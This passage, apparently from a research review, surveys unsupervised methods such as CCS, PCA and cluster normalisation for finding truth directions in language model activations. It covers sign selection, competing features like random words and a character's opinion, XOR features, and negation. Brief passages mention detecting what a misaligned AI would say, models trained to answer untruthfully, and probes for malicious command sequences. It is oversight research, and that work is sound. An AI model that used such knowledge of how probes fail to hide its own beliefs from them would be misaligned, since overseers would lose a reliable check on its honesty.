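Swapping the labels in pair i changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, but (v · −dᵢ)² = (v · dᵢ)², so the sum stays the same for every v.

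The vectors v and −v also give the same sum, which is why the sign remains open.

The proof shows only that the calculation does not use one kind of label. Vicidomini notes that knowledge of the answers still enters before the calculation, in writing the pairs, and after it, in choosing the sign and measuring accuracy. Vicidomini therefore calls the direction label-free up to its sign, given the pairs, rather than unsupervised.

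The proof also applies to any set of pairs. If the true sentence in each pair is also the more familiar one, the differences contain both features, and scrambling the labels does not separate them. The proof also does not show that every pair has equal influence. Pairs with large differences count for more, so Vicidomini rescaled all the differences to the same size and repeated the calculation on four models. The new directions had cosines of 0.966 to 0.984 with the old ones, where 1 means identical. AUROC changed by at most 0.016, so the results did not depend on a few large differences.

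The proof does not cover methods that subtract the average difference, as Burns and colleagues do, because the order within each pair then affects the result. For example, if two pairs both have a difference of 2, subtracting the average leaves 0 and 0. If the second pair is reversed, the differences are 2 and −2, and subtracting their average of 0 changes nothing. Pairs that end in "Yes" and "No" need this subtraction to remove the effect of the answer word.

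### Choosing the sign

Choosing the sign takes few labels. If a direction is 71 per cent accurate, 25 randomly chosen labelled examples would identify the right sign about 99 per cent of the time. But those examples must come from the same source as the questions of interest, because a direction might have one sign on easy facts and the opposite sign on disputed ones.

Choosing the sign separately for each test set, which *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* calls truth-disambiguation, can hide such a reversal. A direction that ranked 80 per cent of the pairs in a new dataset backwards would appear 80 per cent accurate. A test of whether a direction transfers should therefore keep the sign chosen on the first dataset.

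Burns and colleagues proposed a way to choose the sign without labels. Suppose "Tokyo is in Japan" is in group A and "Chicago is in Canada" is in group B. If the groups correspond to truth, exactly one of these statements is true. "Tokyo is in Japan and Chicago is in Canada" must then be false, so the group it falls into is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" instead would produce a true statement, which would fall into the true group.

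This could work even with imperfect groups. Suppose half the statements are true, the grouping is 71 per cent accurate and its errors are independent. Two statements from different groups would then both be true about 21 per cent of the time (0.71 × 0.29), so joining them with "and" would produce a false statement about 79 per cent of the time. If the probe classified the joined statements reliably, a majority vote over many of them would determine the sign.

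*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method requires the same direction to work for both simple and joined statements. *CCS on compound sentences* reports about 500 evaluations of this. Probes trained on one kind of statement were unlikely to work on the other in Llama 2 70B, although there was some transfer in Llama 3 70B. Where transfer fails, the group that a joined statement falls into does not reliably indicate the sign.

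The proposal also assumes that the groups divide statements by truth. A character who believes that Tokyo is in Japan and doesn't believe that Chicago is in Canada should reject the two claims joined by "and". Groups based on that character's beliefs would therefore pass the same test, and the method would label them "true" and "false".

### When most answers are the same

The earlier example with invented activations shows how much balance matters. Truth contributes 2 to the difference when "Yes" is right and −2 when "No" is right. If each is right half the time, the average contribution is 0 and the variance is 4. If "Yes" is right 90 per cent of the time, the average is 1.6. Subtracting it leaves 0.4 for nine pairs in ten and −3.6 for the tenth, so the variance is

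0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44.

At 99 per cent the variance is about 0.16, and at 100 per cent it is zero.

This causes two problems. If another feature contributes a variance of 2, PCA will find truth in the balanced data but the other feature in the data where 90 per cent of the answers are "Yes". Even if the algorithm finds the right direction, most of the "Yes" pairs are only 0.4 from the boundary at zero, so a little noise will put many of them in the wrong group. The badly placed boundary reduces accuracy but does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. With IMDB film reviews, CCS loses both accuracy and AUROC as the training answers become less balanced, so the boundary cannot be the only cause. The loss is somewhat smaller on RTE, a set of questions about whether one text implies another.

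The calculation fits the harm that Canavan and colleagues found from training on only correct maths solutions, but not the lack of harm from only incorrect ones. This could happen if some mistakes were much easier to detect than others. If obvious mistakes contributed −6 to the difference and subtle ones −2, subtracting the average of −4 would leave −2 and 2, which is as much variance as in the balanced example. Correct solutions would also have to vary less than incorrect ones, but nobody has tested this explanation. Someone with unlabelled solutions would not know whether most were correct or incorrect, so they could not tell whether to expect harm.

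Canavan and colleagues mention a possible remedy in which the model's own answers serve as rough labels and the data is resampled until it looks balanced, but they point out that this could fail if the answers follow some other feature. Pairs of true and false sentences like Vicidomini's avoid the problem because no average has to be removed, but someone must know the facts to write them. Yes-or-no pairs don't require that knowledge, but they depend on a balance that nobody can check without labels.

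Canavan and colleagues also tested a probe on computer commands after training it on labelled comparisons of numbers, so the balance of the command data could not affect its training. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, while the unlabelled methods reached at most 0.75 on almost entirely safe data. But with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved on balanced data. A few easy labels can therefore be more useful than a large unlabelled collection, but only if the model represents the easy and hard tasks in related ways.

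The safe and malicious sequences in the command data also differed in authorship. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore pick out some of the safe sequences by recognising the weaker model's commands, even with perfectly balanced data.

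## Proofs and experiments with competing features

Even with balanced pairs and the right sign, a paired-difference method may group statements by something other than truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. They also added competing features to the texts and recorded which feature each method found.

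### Zero loss at 50 per cent accuracy

The first theorem starts with any property that each question either has or lacks, such as being about a city or matching the result of a coin toss. Let h be 1 for the questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" completion a score of h and the "No" completion a score of 1 − h. Its CCS loss on every pair is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0.

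The first bracket is h − h, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0. The average that CCS uses to classify a pair, (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2, equals h, so the probe sorts the questions by the chosen property, which in this table is whether a question is about a city.

| Question | Right answer | h | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tokyo in Japan? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
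| Is Chicago in Canada? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Does "gato" mean "cat"? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Does "gato" mean "dog"? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe answers two of the four questions correctly, and so does the probe with its sign reversed. A perfect truth probe would have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the truth probe. All 16 ways to assign 1 or 0 to the four questions have a loss of zero, but only one gives the right answers.

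Trained probes never reach a loss of exactly zero, because their scores always lie strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem covers these probes, showing how to make any probe give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the construction subtracts both of the pair's scores from 1. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which moves the pair to the other group.

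In this example the consistency term stays at 0.01, but the original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it measures only how close the scores are to 0, not how close they are to 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a symmetrical version, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This gives 0.01 both before and after the change. The conclusion also holds for the original loss, because swapping the two scores moves the pair to the other group without changing that loss.

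Neither theorem shows that CCS will learn such a probe. CCS can only use one direction in the activations and a constant, and perhaps no direction produces the scores in the table. Even if one does, training may find a different direction. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the outcome depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the training procedure, which together favour the most prominent feature. The theorems refute the argument that the loss alone identifies truth, but CCS might still find truth in practice.

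Measuring accuracy on new pairs helps rule out a direction that merely fits random labels on the training pairs, because it would do no better than chance on other pairs. If a property carries over to new pairs, the activations must reflect it, but it could still be topic, opinion or one of many other features.

### How many features behave like truth?

Burns had anticipated that CCS might find something other than the model's own view, and saw the method as a way to produce a short list of candidates. Burns thought a very capable model would represent only a few features that behave like truth: human opinion, the model's own view, and perhaps what a misaligned AI system would say. Researchers could then use further tests to distinguish them. For example, on questions too hard for people, a feature for human opinion should give scores near 0.5, while one for the model's own view should give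 confident scores.

Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, doubted that the list would be short, because language models are good at role-play and so might represent hundreds of viewpoints that disagree in complicated, overlapping ways. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Stricter logical tests would exclude a coin toss but not a coherent set of beliefs.

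The number of candidates is less of a problem than finding a test that chooses correctly among them. Choosing one of 256 takes only eight yes-or-no decisions, and Burns thought that even ten would not change the problem much. Burns's test with hard questions could exclude ordinary human opinion, but a model might also simulate an expert who is confidently wrong about them.

Burns also argued that the list is short because a model has little reason to work out what Bill Gates would think of a random question unless the text mentions him. This concerns which features are active while the model reads a particular text. The experiments with another person's opinion don't contradict it, because they put that person in the text.

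### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: Chinchilla, a left-to-right model with 70 billion parameters; T5-11B; and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They applied CCS, PCA and k-means to contrast pairs, running each method with 50 random seeds. Each experiment compared ordinary wording with a changed version.

The simplest experiment used film reviews. Each review appeared twice, once followed by a sentence calling it "positive" and once by a sentence calling it "negative". An unrelated word was then added to the end of both versions, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. With Chinchilla, all three methods had classified the reviews well before the change, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent after it. PCA and k-means now separated "Banana" texts from "Shed" texts. CCS gave different results from run to run,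 although the runs differed only in the probe's random starting point, and a substantial number of them separated the two words with 100 per cent accuracy.

The activations still contained the information about the reviews. A probe trained with labels classified the reviews well, although Farquhar and colleagues measured this on the probe's own training examples, where high accuracy is easy to get. Laurito and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with separate test examples and different random words. Their labelled probe reached 94 per cent accuracy, while the top component of the differences reached 51 per cent and CCS 53 per cent.

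The effect varied between models and tasks. When Chinchilla sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, PCA and k-means mostly still found the right answer, because correctness remained more salient than the added word. The instruction-trained T5 was also less affected, though some CCS runs picked out the added words "Banana" and "Shed".

The researchers always took the activation from the last token, so the added word also moved the source from "positive" or "negative" to "Banana" or "Shed". Schouten and Bloem found that moving one token past the answer word could alone ruin the top component's accuracy. Part of the fall to 50 per cent may therefore have come from the new position, but position alone can't explain why the groups matched the random words so well.

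### Alice's stated opinion

Real datasets rarely contain features as artificial as "Banana" and "Shed", so the next experiment used an opinion. The text described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by Alice's opinion of whether it was positive or negative, chosen at random, and then the question "What do you think?" The two completions were "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative".

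With Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. CCS no longer varied much between runs. The results were similar on other tasks and at every layer of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues tried. One statement of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the original T5, but the instruction-trained T5 needed several, such as "She says it's clearly positive".

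The methods may have clustered the activations by what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. The completion that agrees with Alice repeats a word the text has already used for her opinion, so the methods may have detected only whether the two instances of "positive" or "negative" match. That requires no representation of Alice's beliefs. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because agreeing with Alice and repeating her word always occur together. Under either explanation, the groups did not follow the sentiment of the review.

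Which completion counts as correct is also debatable. The text says that everyone copies Alice, and the completion reports what the speaker thinks, so "I think it is positive" is a sensible continuation after Alice has called a scathing review positive. A direction that matched Alice's opinion might be tracking what the speaker would say next. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a cleaner test, in which researchers train a model to answer untruthfully in particular contexts.

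### Alice's implied opinion

Farquhar and colleagues used the same introduction for every question to avoid including a word that reveals the opinion. In the introduction, Alice chose between two topics for each of three short texts. In the changed version, she chose correctly except when the topic was a company, and the introduction explained that she avoided saying "Company" because she disliked capitalism. The model then read a new text and a completion giving Alice's choice. Half of the new texts were about companies.

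On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted that Alice would give the wrong topic, although the same probes did well on the other texts. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other texts, because choosing it on the company texts could have hidden this effect. PCA and k-means still gave the correct topic for most company texts. However, a plot of the top three components showed four groups, divided by both the right choice and whether the text was about a company, so another algorithm could have split them differently.

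This experiment is the most interesting, because to predict Alice's answer a probe must combine her habit with the topic of a new text, but it is also the least robust. The instruction-trained T5 classified both kinds of text accurately with or without Alice's dislike of companies. For the original T5, CCS mostly seemed to learn whether a text was about a company, even under the ordinary introduction. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect on three other models and found high accuracy throughout.

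The completion read "Alice says" followed by her choice, so the correct prediction was the topic she chose, even though that topic was wrong. A probe that tracked her choice could be responding to what the model expected the text to say, rather than to a representation of anyone's beliefs.

### Instructions that change the groups

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether ordinary differences in wording matter without an added competing feature. They asked Chinchilla whether proposed answers to TruthfulQA questions were true or false. One version of the prompt added an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Another presented the same instruction as given to a "Professor Smith". All three methods did poorly with the plain wording and better with either addition, and PCA and k-means improved most. The other two models showed less systematic differences, and most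 results for the original T5 were near chance.

Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B on CommonClaim. The top component's accuracy was 66 per cent with the plain wording and 79 per cent with either addition. CCS scored 66 per cent with the plain wording, 73 per cent with the instruction alone and 76 per cent with the professor. The labelled probe scored 81 per cent in all three cases.

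Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to be literal shouldn't matter if a method detects what a model knows. The labelled probe's steady score suggests a narrower conclusion, that the instruction made information about the right answer more salient without much changing how much of it a simple classifier could extract. Someone with no labels still has a practical problem, because the plain wording is a natural choice and nothing in the unlabelled data shows that adding the professor would improve the results.

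### Agreement between CCS and PCA

If CCS used the logic of truth to find its direction, we might expect its answers to differ from those of PCA, which ignores that logic. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods question by question and found that, in every comparison, they agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that are each 80 per cent accurate would agree on 68 per cent of yes-or-no questions, with both right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent.

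By itself, the extra agreement is weak evidence against CCS, because two methods that had both found truth would also make some of the same mistakes, since some questions are harder for the model than others. The agreement is stronger evidence when combined with the tests by Schouten and Bloem, in which the consistency term added little to accuracy, and the experiments with "Banana" and Alice, in which the two methods often found the same wrong feature.

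### Why an added word does not cancel

The random-word result is puzzling because both completions in a pair end in "Banana", so subtraction should cancel the word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would score both completions 1 and get the worst possible CCS loss, 1² + 1² = 2.

Samuel Marks raised this puzzle in an online discussion of the paper. Rohin Shah, who worked on it, replied that the model might also represent the combination of the added word and the answer word. For example, one number in the activation could be 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

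| Added word | "Positive" completion | "Negative" completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Like the combination of topic and answer word that Laurito and colleagues describe, this number remains after the subtraction and the removal of the average difference. Its average difference is 0 if half the pairs have each word. The resulting probe is the one from the first theorem, with h equal to 1 for questions that end in "Banana".

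A combination of this kind is called an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions is true. Reversing the sign of the number in the table gives the XOR of "ends in Banana" and "says positive".

In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024), Shah also pointed out that truth in a contrast pair is a combination of this kind. "Positive" is correct for an enthusiastic review and incorrect for a scathing one, so correctness depends on the review and the answer word together. Removing every combination that involves the answer word would therefore also remove truth.

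### Marks's test of arbitrary combinations

Marks doubted that a model would represent combinations it had no apparent use for, and ran experiments to show that Shah was wrong. He took true and false statements about cities, with and without "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then used labels to train probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop.

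The probes could identify the combination of the speaker's name and "not" almost perfectly, although there was no obvious reason for the model to compute it. Marks also subtracted separate averages from statements with and without "not", which prevented a probe from detecting "not" itself but left its combination with the speaker's name detectable. The same happens in contrast pairs, where removing the average effect of the answer word leaves its combinations with other features intact.

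In a copy of the model with scrambled weights, probes could still detect the name and "not" separately but did no better than 75 per cent on their combination. A probe can reach 75 per cent without representing the combination by outputting "yes" whenever either feature is present, which is wrong in only one of the four cases, when both are present. The combinations therefore seem to come from the model's training, and not only from passing words through a large network.

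Marks and the commenters on his post considered several explanations. A model might compute many combinations in case they are useful later in the text. Alternatively, it might represent "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, because the same parts of the network process both features, and a probe could detect the combination from this difference. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, combining the speaker's name with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and reached at most 75 per cent. It is unclear how general the effect is.

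The combinations in Marks's data were much less salient than the features that made them up. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, but their combination became visible only from about the sixth onwards. In the random-word experiment, however, the combination with "Banana" was the top component. This can happen because subtraction and the removal of the average leave only truth and other combinations with the answer word, so even a weak combination can become the top component if truth is weaker.

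Marks also noted that a labelled probe trained only on statements about geography might learn a mixture of two directions, one for truth and one for the combination of truth and geography, because both would fit the training data equally well. On other subjects, the combination direction would label true statements false and false statements true. Marks calculated that if the two directions were equally salient, the probe would do no better than guessing on new subjects. In practice, labelled probes often transfer to new kinds of data better than this, which also suggests that such combinations are usually less salient.

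### Cluster normalisation

If competing features survive because they combine with the answer word, one possible repair is to process each kind of text separately. Laurito and colleagues proposed a method called cluster normalisation that does this without labels for truth or for the competing feature. It has four steps:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and decides for itself how many there are.
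3. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" activation from every "positive" activation and rescale the results. Do the same for "negative".
4. Take the differences within pairs and apply PCA or CCS as usual.

In the additive account, averaging a pair cancels the answer word and truth but keeps the shared content, including "Banana" or "Shed", while subtracting does the opposite. Clusters of the averages can therefore separate the two added words without separating right completions from wrong ones.

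Suppose the combination with the added word contributes 4 to the difference for "Banana" pairs and −4 for "Shed" pairs, while truth contributes 2 or −2 along another axis. Across all pairs, the combination has a variance of 16 and truth a variance of 4, so PCA finds the added word. If step 2 puts the "Banana" and "Shed" pairs in different clusters, the combination's contribution is constant within each cluster, and subtracting the cluster's average removes it. PCA then finds truth, which still varies within both clusters.

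The table shows test accuracies in per cent on film reviews for Mistral-7B. Usual normalisation subtracts averages over the whole collection.

| Added feature | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Top component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top component | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |

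Cluster normalisation helped most with the random words, which it was designed to handle, and the gains also appeared on average across six models. Laurito and colleagues used it only in training and applied the usual normalisation to the test examples, so the direction had to work without using information about each example's cluster.

The result for Alice's opinion is harder to interpret. Average CCS accuracy was close to chance before the repair, but only a few of the Mistral probes tracked Alice's opinion, so most of the inaccurate probes must have tracked some other feature. In some of the other models, probes did often track Alice's opinion instead of the truth, but less than in the original experiments.

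Cluster normalisation barely changed the effect of the professor's instruction on CommonClaim, where accuracies changed by at most one percentage point. Every text contains the instruction, so the algorithm cannot use it to sort the texts into clusters. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

The method also assumes that the pair averages contain no information about truth. Both statements in a film-review pair contain the same review, and its sentiment determines which statement is true. If the clusters separated enthusiastic reviews from scathing ones, "positive" would always be right in one cluster and always wrong in the other. Subtracting each cluster's average would then remove the information about truth. The gains in the table suggest that this was not a major problem here, but checking this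 requires labels.

### More realistic features on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues tested competing features that could plausibly occur in real data. Each school maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and Llama 3.1 8B had to judge whether the first solution shown was more correct than the second. In one version, the text included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In the others, one randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation or used the past or future tense.

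The professor's agreement lowered accuracy the most, by more than 10 percentage points for most methods compared with the original problems. With extra punctuation, most results stayed within 5 points of the original, and with a different tense most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's agreement had a larger effect because it is a more salient feature than punctuation or tense, but they did not measure salience separately.

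The comparison included prompting the model and training a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, as well as CCS and PCA, so distraction by a salient feature is not limited to clustering. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA when the professor was present, possibly because the professor gave a different number for each problem, leaving the algorithm no single word such as "Banana" by which to group the texts.

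Two other tests used features already in the data. In LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, factual correctness and political leaning are uncorrelated. When Canavan and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was left-wing, all methods mainly predicted political leaning, as they should. When they asked whether the same statement was factually correct, all methods except ensembles of PCA directions still followed political leaning more closely than correctness. A small model may lack the information to tell whether many of these statements are correct, which would make their political leaning easier to find.

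The other test used comments on news articles. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly reuses the model's own answers as examples. These results are more worrying than the "Banana" result because the competing features come from ordinary text, and the researchers stated clearly in the prompts which feature they wanted.

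Hidden features may also have affected the computer-command task, where unlabelled methods did badly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this partly to sequence length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so sorting by length would give little information about which were safe.

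### Questions without a factual answer

A method that sorts statements into true and false may confidently label statements that are neither. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between.

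They measured this with a ratio called relative confidence. It is half the variance of the maths scores divided by the variance of an equal mixture of maths and political scores. Suppose maths solutions score 2 or −2 equally often and political claims score 1 or −1 equally often. The maths scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores a variance of 1, so the mixture has a variance of 2.5 and the ratio is 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. If both kinds of statement had the same spread and average, the ratio would be 50 per cent. A ratio close to 100 per cent would mean that nearly all the variation came from the maths solutions.

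With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods ranked maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But relative confidence was below 60 per cent for every method that did not use labels for the mixed task. Ranking answerable questions well therefore did not guarantee that a method would show uncertainty about unanswerable ones.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated maths from politics, which gives a low ratio because the distance between the two groups adds to the total variance. The prompting method that reuses its own answers came to treat all the politically liberal answers as correct. The maths and political texts looked very different, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this unrealistic mixture made the CCS kind of failure more likely. The prompting method's failure is harder to dismiss because it divided political claims in a plausible way that had nothing to do with fact.

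### Combining many directions

If truth lies along the second or tenth principal component, using several components might recover it. Canavan and colleagues combined either 128 or 256 directions, taken from PCA or chosen at random. One version added the directions one at a time, reversing any direction whose answers disagreed with the combined answers so far on more than half the examples. Another gave more weight to directions that worked well on labelled comparisons of numbers. They also trained probes using both the CCS loss and the labels from these easy comparisons.

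The PCA ensembles avoided following political leaning on the fact-checking data but did not solve the problem with toxic and sexually explicit comments. Giving every direction the same variance, to stop the most salient ones from dominating, made results worse on the maths problems with the professor. Combining directions can help when the top component is wrong, but agreement between many directions may still reflect a feature other than truth. Someone without labels for the task would not know whether the ensemble had found truth or another feature.

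## Tests across negation, likelihood and subject matter

Unlike random words such as "Banana", some features usually accompany truth, including how likely a model finds a statement's wording. Adding "not" can separate likelihood from truth. "Paris is in France" is true and ends with a word that a model expects. "Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is still the country a model is most likely to predict. A direction that tracks likelihood should therefore rank true statements above false ones when they are affirmative, and below them when they are negated.

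### Probable text and true text

To measure how closely truth and likelihood go together, Marks and Tegmark calculated the correlation between each statement's truth value and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, separately for each kind of statement. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
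|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations, negated | −0.89 |

A score that measured only likelihood would appear to detect truth very well on the first two collections but be mostly wrong on the other two.

Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset of 10,000 texts that contain no factual claims. Each text ends with either LLaMA-13B's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. They trained supervised probes to tell these endings apart, then tested the probes on true and false statements. The probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

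Probes trained on truth did better. In the two larger models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy. All three methods tested, including CCS, achieved this. Likelihood would also do well on these translations, so the negated ones are a harder test, because a probe for likelihood would rank them backwards. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved average accuracy, largely because the probes then did better on negated Spanish translations.

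These results show that the activations contain information about truth that likelihood cannot explain. But most of these probes were trained with labels, so the results don't show that an unlabelled method would find that information.

### Labelled probes that failed on "not"

Training a probe on labelled statements does not prevent the problem if few of them are negated. SAPLMA, a probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is a small neural network, so it can use more complicated patterns than a single direction. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it the same year for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. They trained it on affirmative statements about several subjects and tested it on a subject they had left out.

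The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to 37 to 41 per cent on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For statements about companies, negation reduced accuracy from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent.

The reversal was only partial, since an otherwise equally good probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18 per cent on the negated facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of these facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60 per cent. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

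### A general direction and one that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a more specific explanation, in which two directions carry information about truth and one of them reverses when a statement contains "not". They approximate an activation as

m + τg + τpr.

Here m is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, g is the general truth direction, and r is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The formula becomes m + τ(g + r) for affirmative statements and m + τ(g − r) for negated ones.

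Suppose g is (1, 0), r is (0, 2) and the averages are zero. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn the direction g + r, which is (1, 2).

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score along g | Score along g + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −1 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | 1 | −3 |
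| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 |

The affirmative direction gives both negated statements the wrong sign, while the general direction classifies all four statements correctly. Affirmative statements alone are not enough to identify which part of g + r will reverse under negation, because both parts match their truth equally well.

Put more simply, the second number in these activations is 2 when a statement pairs Paris with France and −2 when it pairs Paris with Japan. The polarity-sensitive direction might therefore reflect how closely two names are associated, a feature that Marks and Tegmark also suggested, or it might reflect whether the claim would be true without "not". Both explanations fit these statements equally well.

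Bürger and colleagues used labelled statements on six subjects, in affirmative and negated form, to estimate the general direction g and the polarity-sensitive direction r, mainly from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They tested the directions on each subject after estimating them from the other five. The general direction had AUROCs close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, whereas the polarity-sensitive direction had AUROCs close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked for German translations and for statements joined with "and" or "or", which were not in its training data. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in five other models.

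This is good evidence for a shared direction across simple facts, but Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions is only a minimum. When they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements but failed on other subjects, so some features correlate with truth in only one subject.

### What an unlabelled method finds

In the example above, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. PCA would choose the second and put "Paris is in France" in the same group as "Paris is not in France". If a researcher used affirmative examples to decide which group to label true, every affirmative statement would be classified correctly and every negated one incorrectly, for an overall accuracy of 50 per cent.

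In July 2026, Vicidomini found nearly this result in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test used minimal pairs, as before, but mixed affirmative pairs with negated ones, such as "The Sun is not a planet" and "The Sun is not a star". Vicidomini found the main direction of the differences without labels for truth or polarity. At layer 15, its cosine with the polarity-sensitive direction was 0.959, and its cosine with the general truth direction was only 0.157. (A cosine of 0 means that two directions are at right angles.)

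The recovered direction, which Vicidomini describes as the polarity direction, separates true from false statements, with the sign reversed for negated statements. It does not sort statements by whether they contain "not", because both members of each pair have the same polarity and subtraction removes that feature.

A researcher who tested only affirmative statements could easily miss this failure. In the same model, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which required labels, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The activations contained the information needed to classify negated statements, but it was less salient than the signal that reversed under negation.

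The formula also explains what determines the order. If g and r are at right angles, the cosine between the affirmative direction g + r and the negated direction g − r is

(|g|² − |r|²) / (|g|² + |r|²),

where |g| and |r| are the lengths of the two vectors. When r is much longer, the cosine is close to −1, and affirmative and negated statements separate in opposite directions. When the lengths are equal it is 0, and when g is much longer it is close to 1. Vicidomini measured −0.415. On this account, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 2.4 times as much variation as the general one, so an unlabelled method should find it first.

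In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in later layers, and the same in still later ones. The direction can also reverse without the word "not". In the same model, true and false statements containing "larger than" separated in the opposite direction from those containing "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

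### Pairing each statement with its negation

Pairing each statement with its negation instead, and subtracting one from the other, cancels the polarity-sensitive part and leaves only the general truth direction. In the example, subtracting "Paris is not in France" from "Paris is in France" gives (1, 2) − (−1, 2) = (2, 0). The same subtraction for Japan gives (−1, −2) − (1, −2) = (−2, 0). This requires someone to know which statement contains "not", but not which is true.

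Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on pairs like these. On subjects left out of training, its average accuracy was 84.8 per cent, compared with 94.6 per cent for a labelled probe. An unlabelled method can thus work on negated statements when the pairs are designed for it. But its accuracy varied more across training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points compared with 0.7 for the labelled probe. The additive formula would predict a smaller gap between the two methods, so the differences between paired activations probably contained other features.

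### Evidence for a shared direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that failures on negation come from the models more than from the probes. They trained four kinds of labelled probe on affirmative statements about one subject, then tested them on negated statements about the same subject. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Subjects on which the probes transferred to negations, out of six |
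|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
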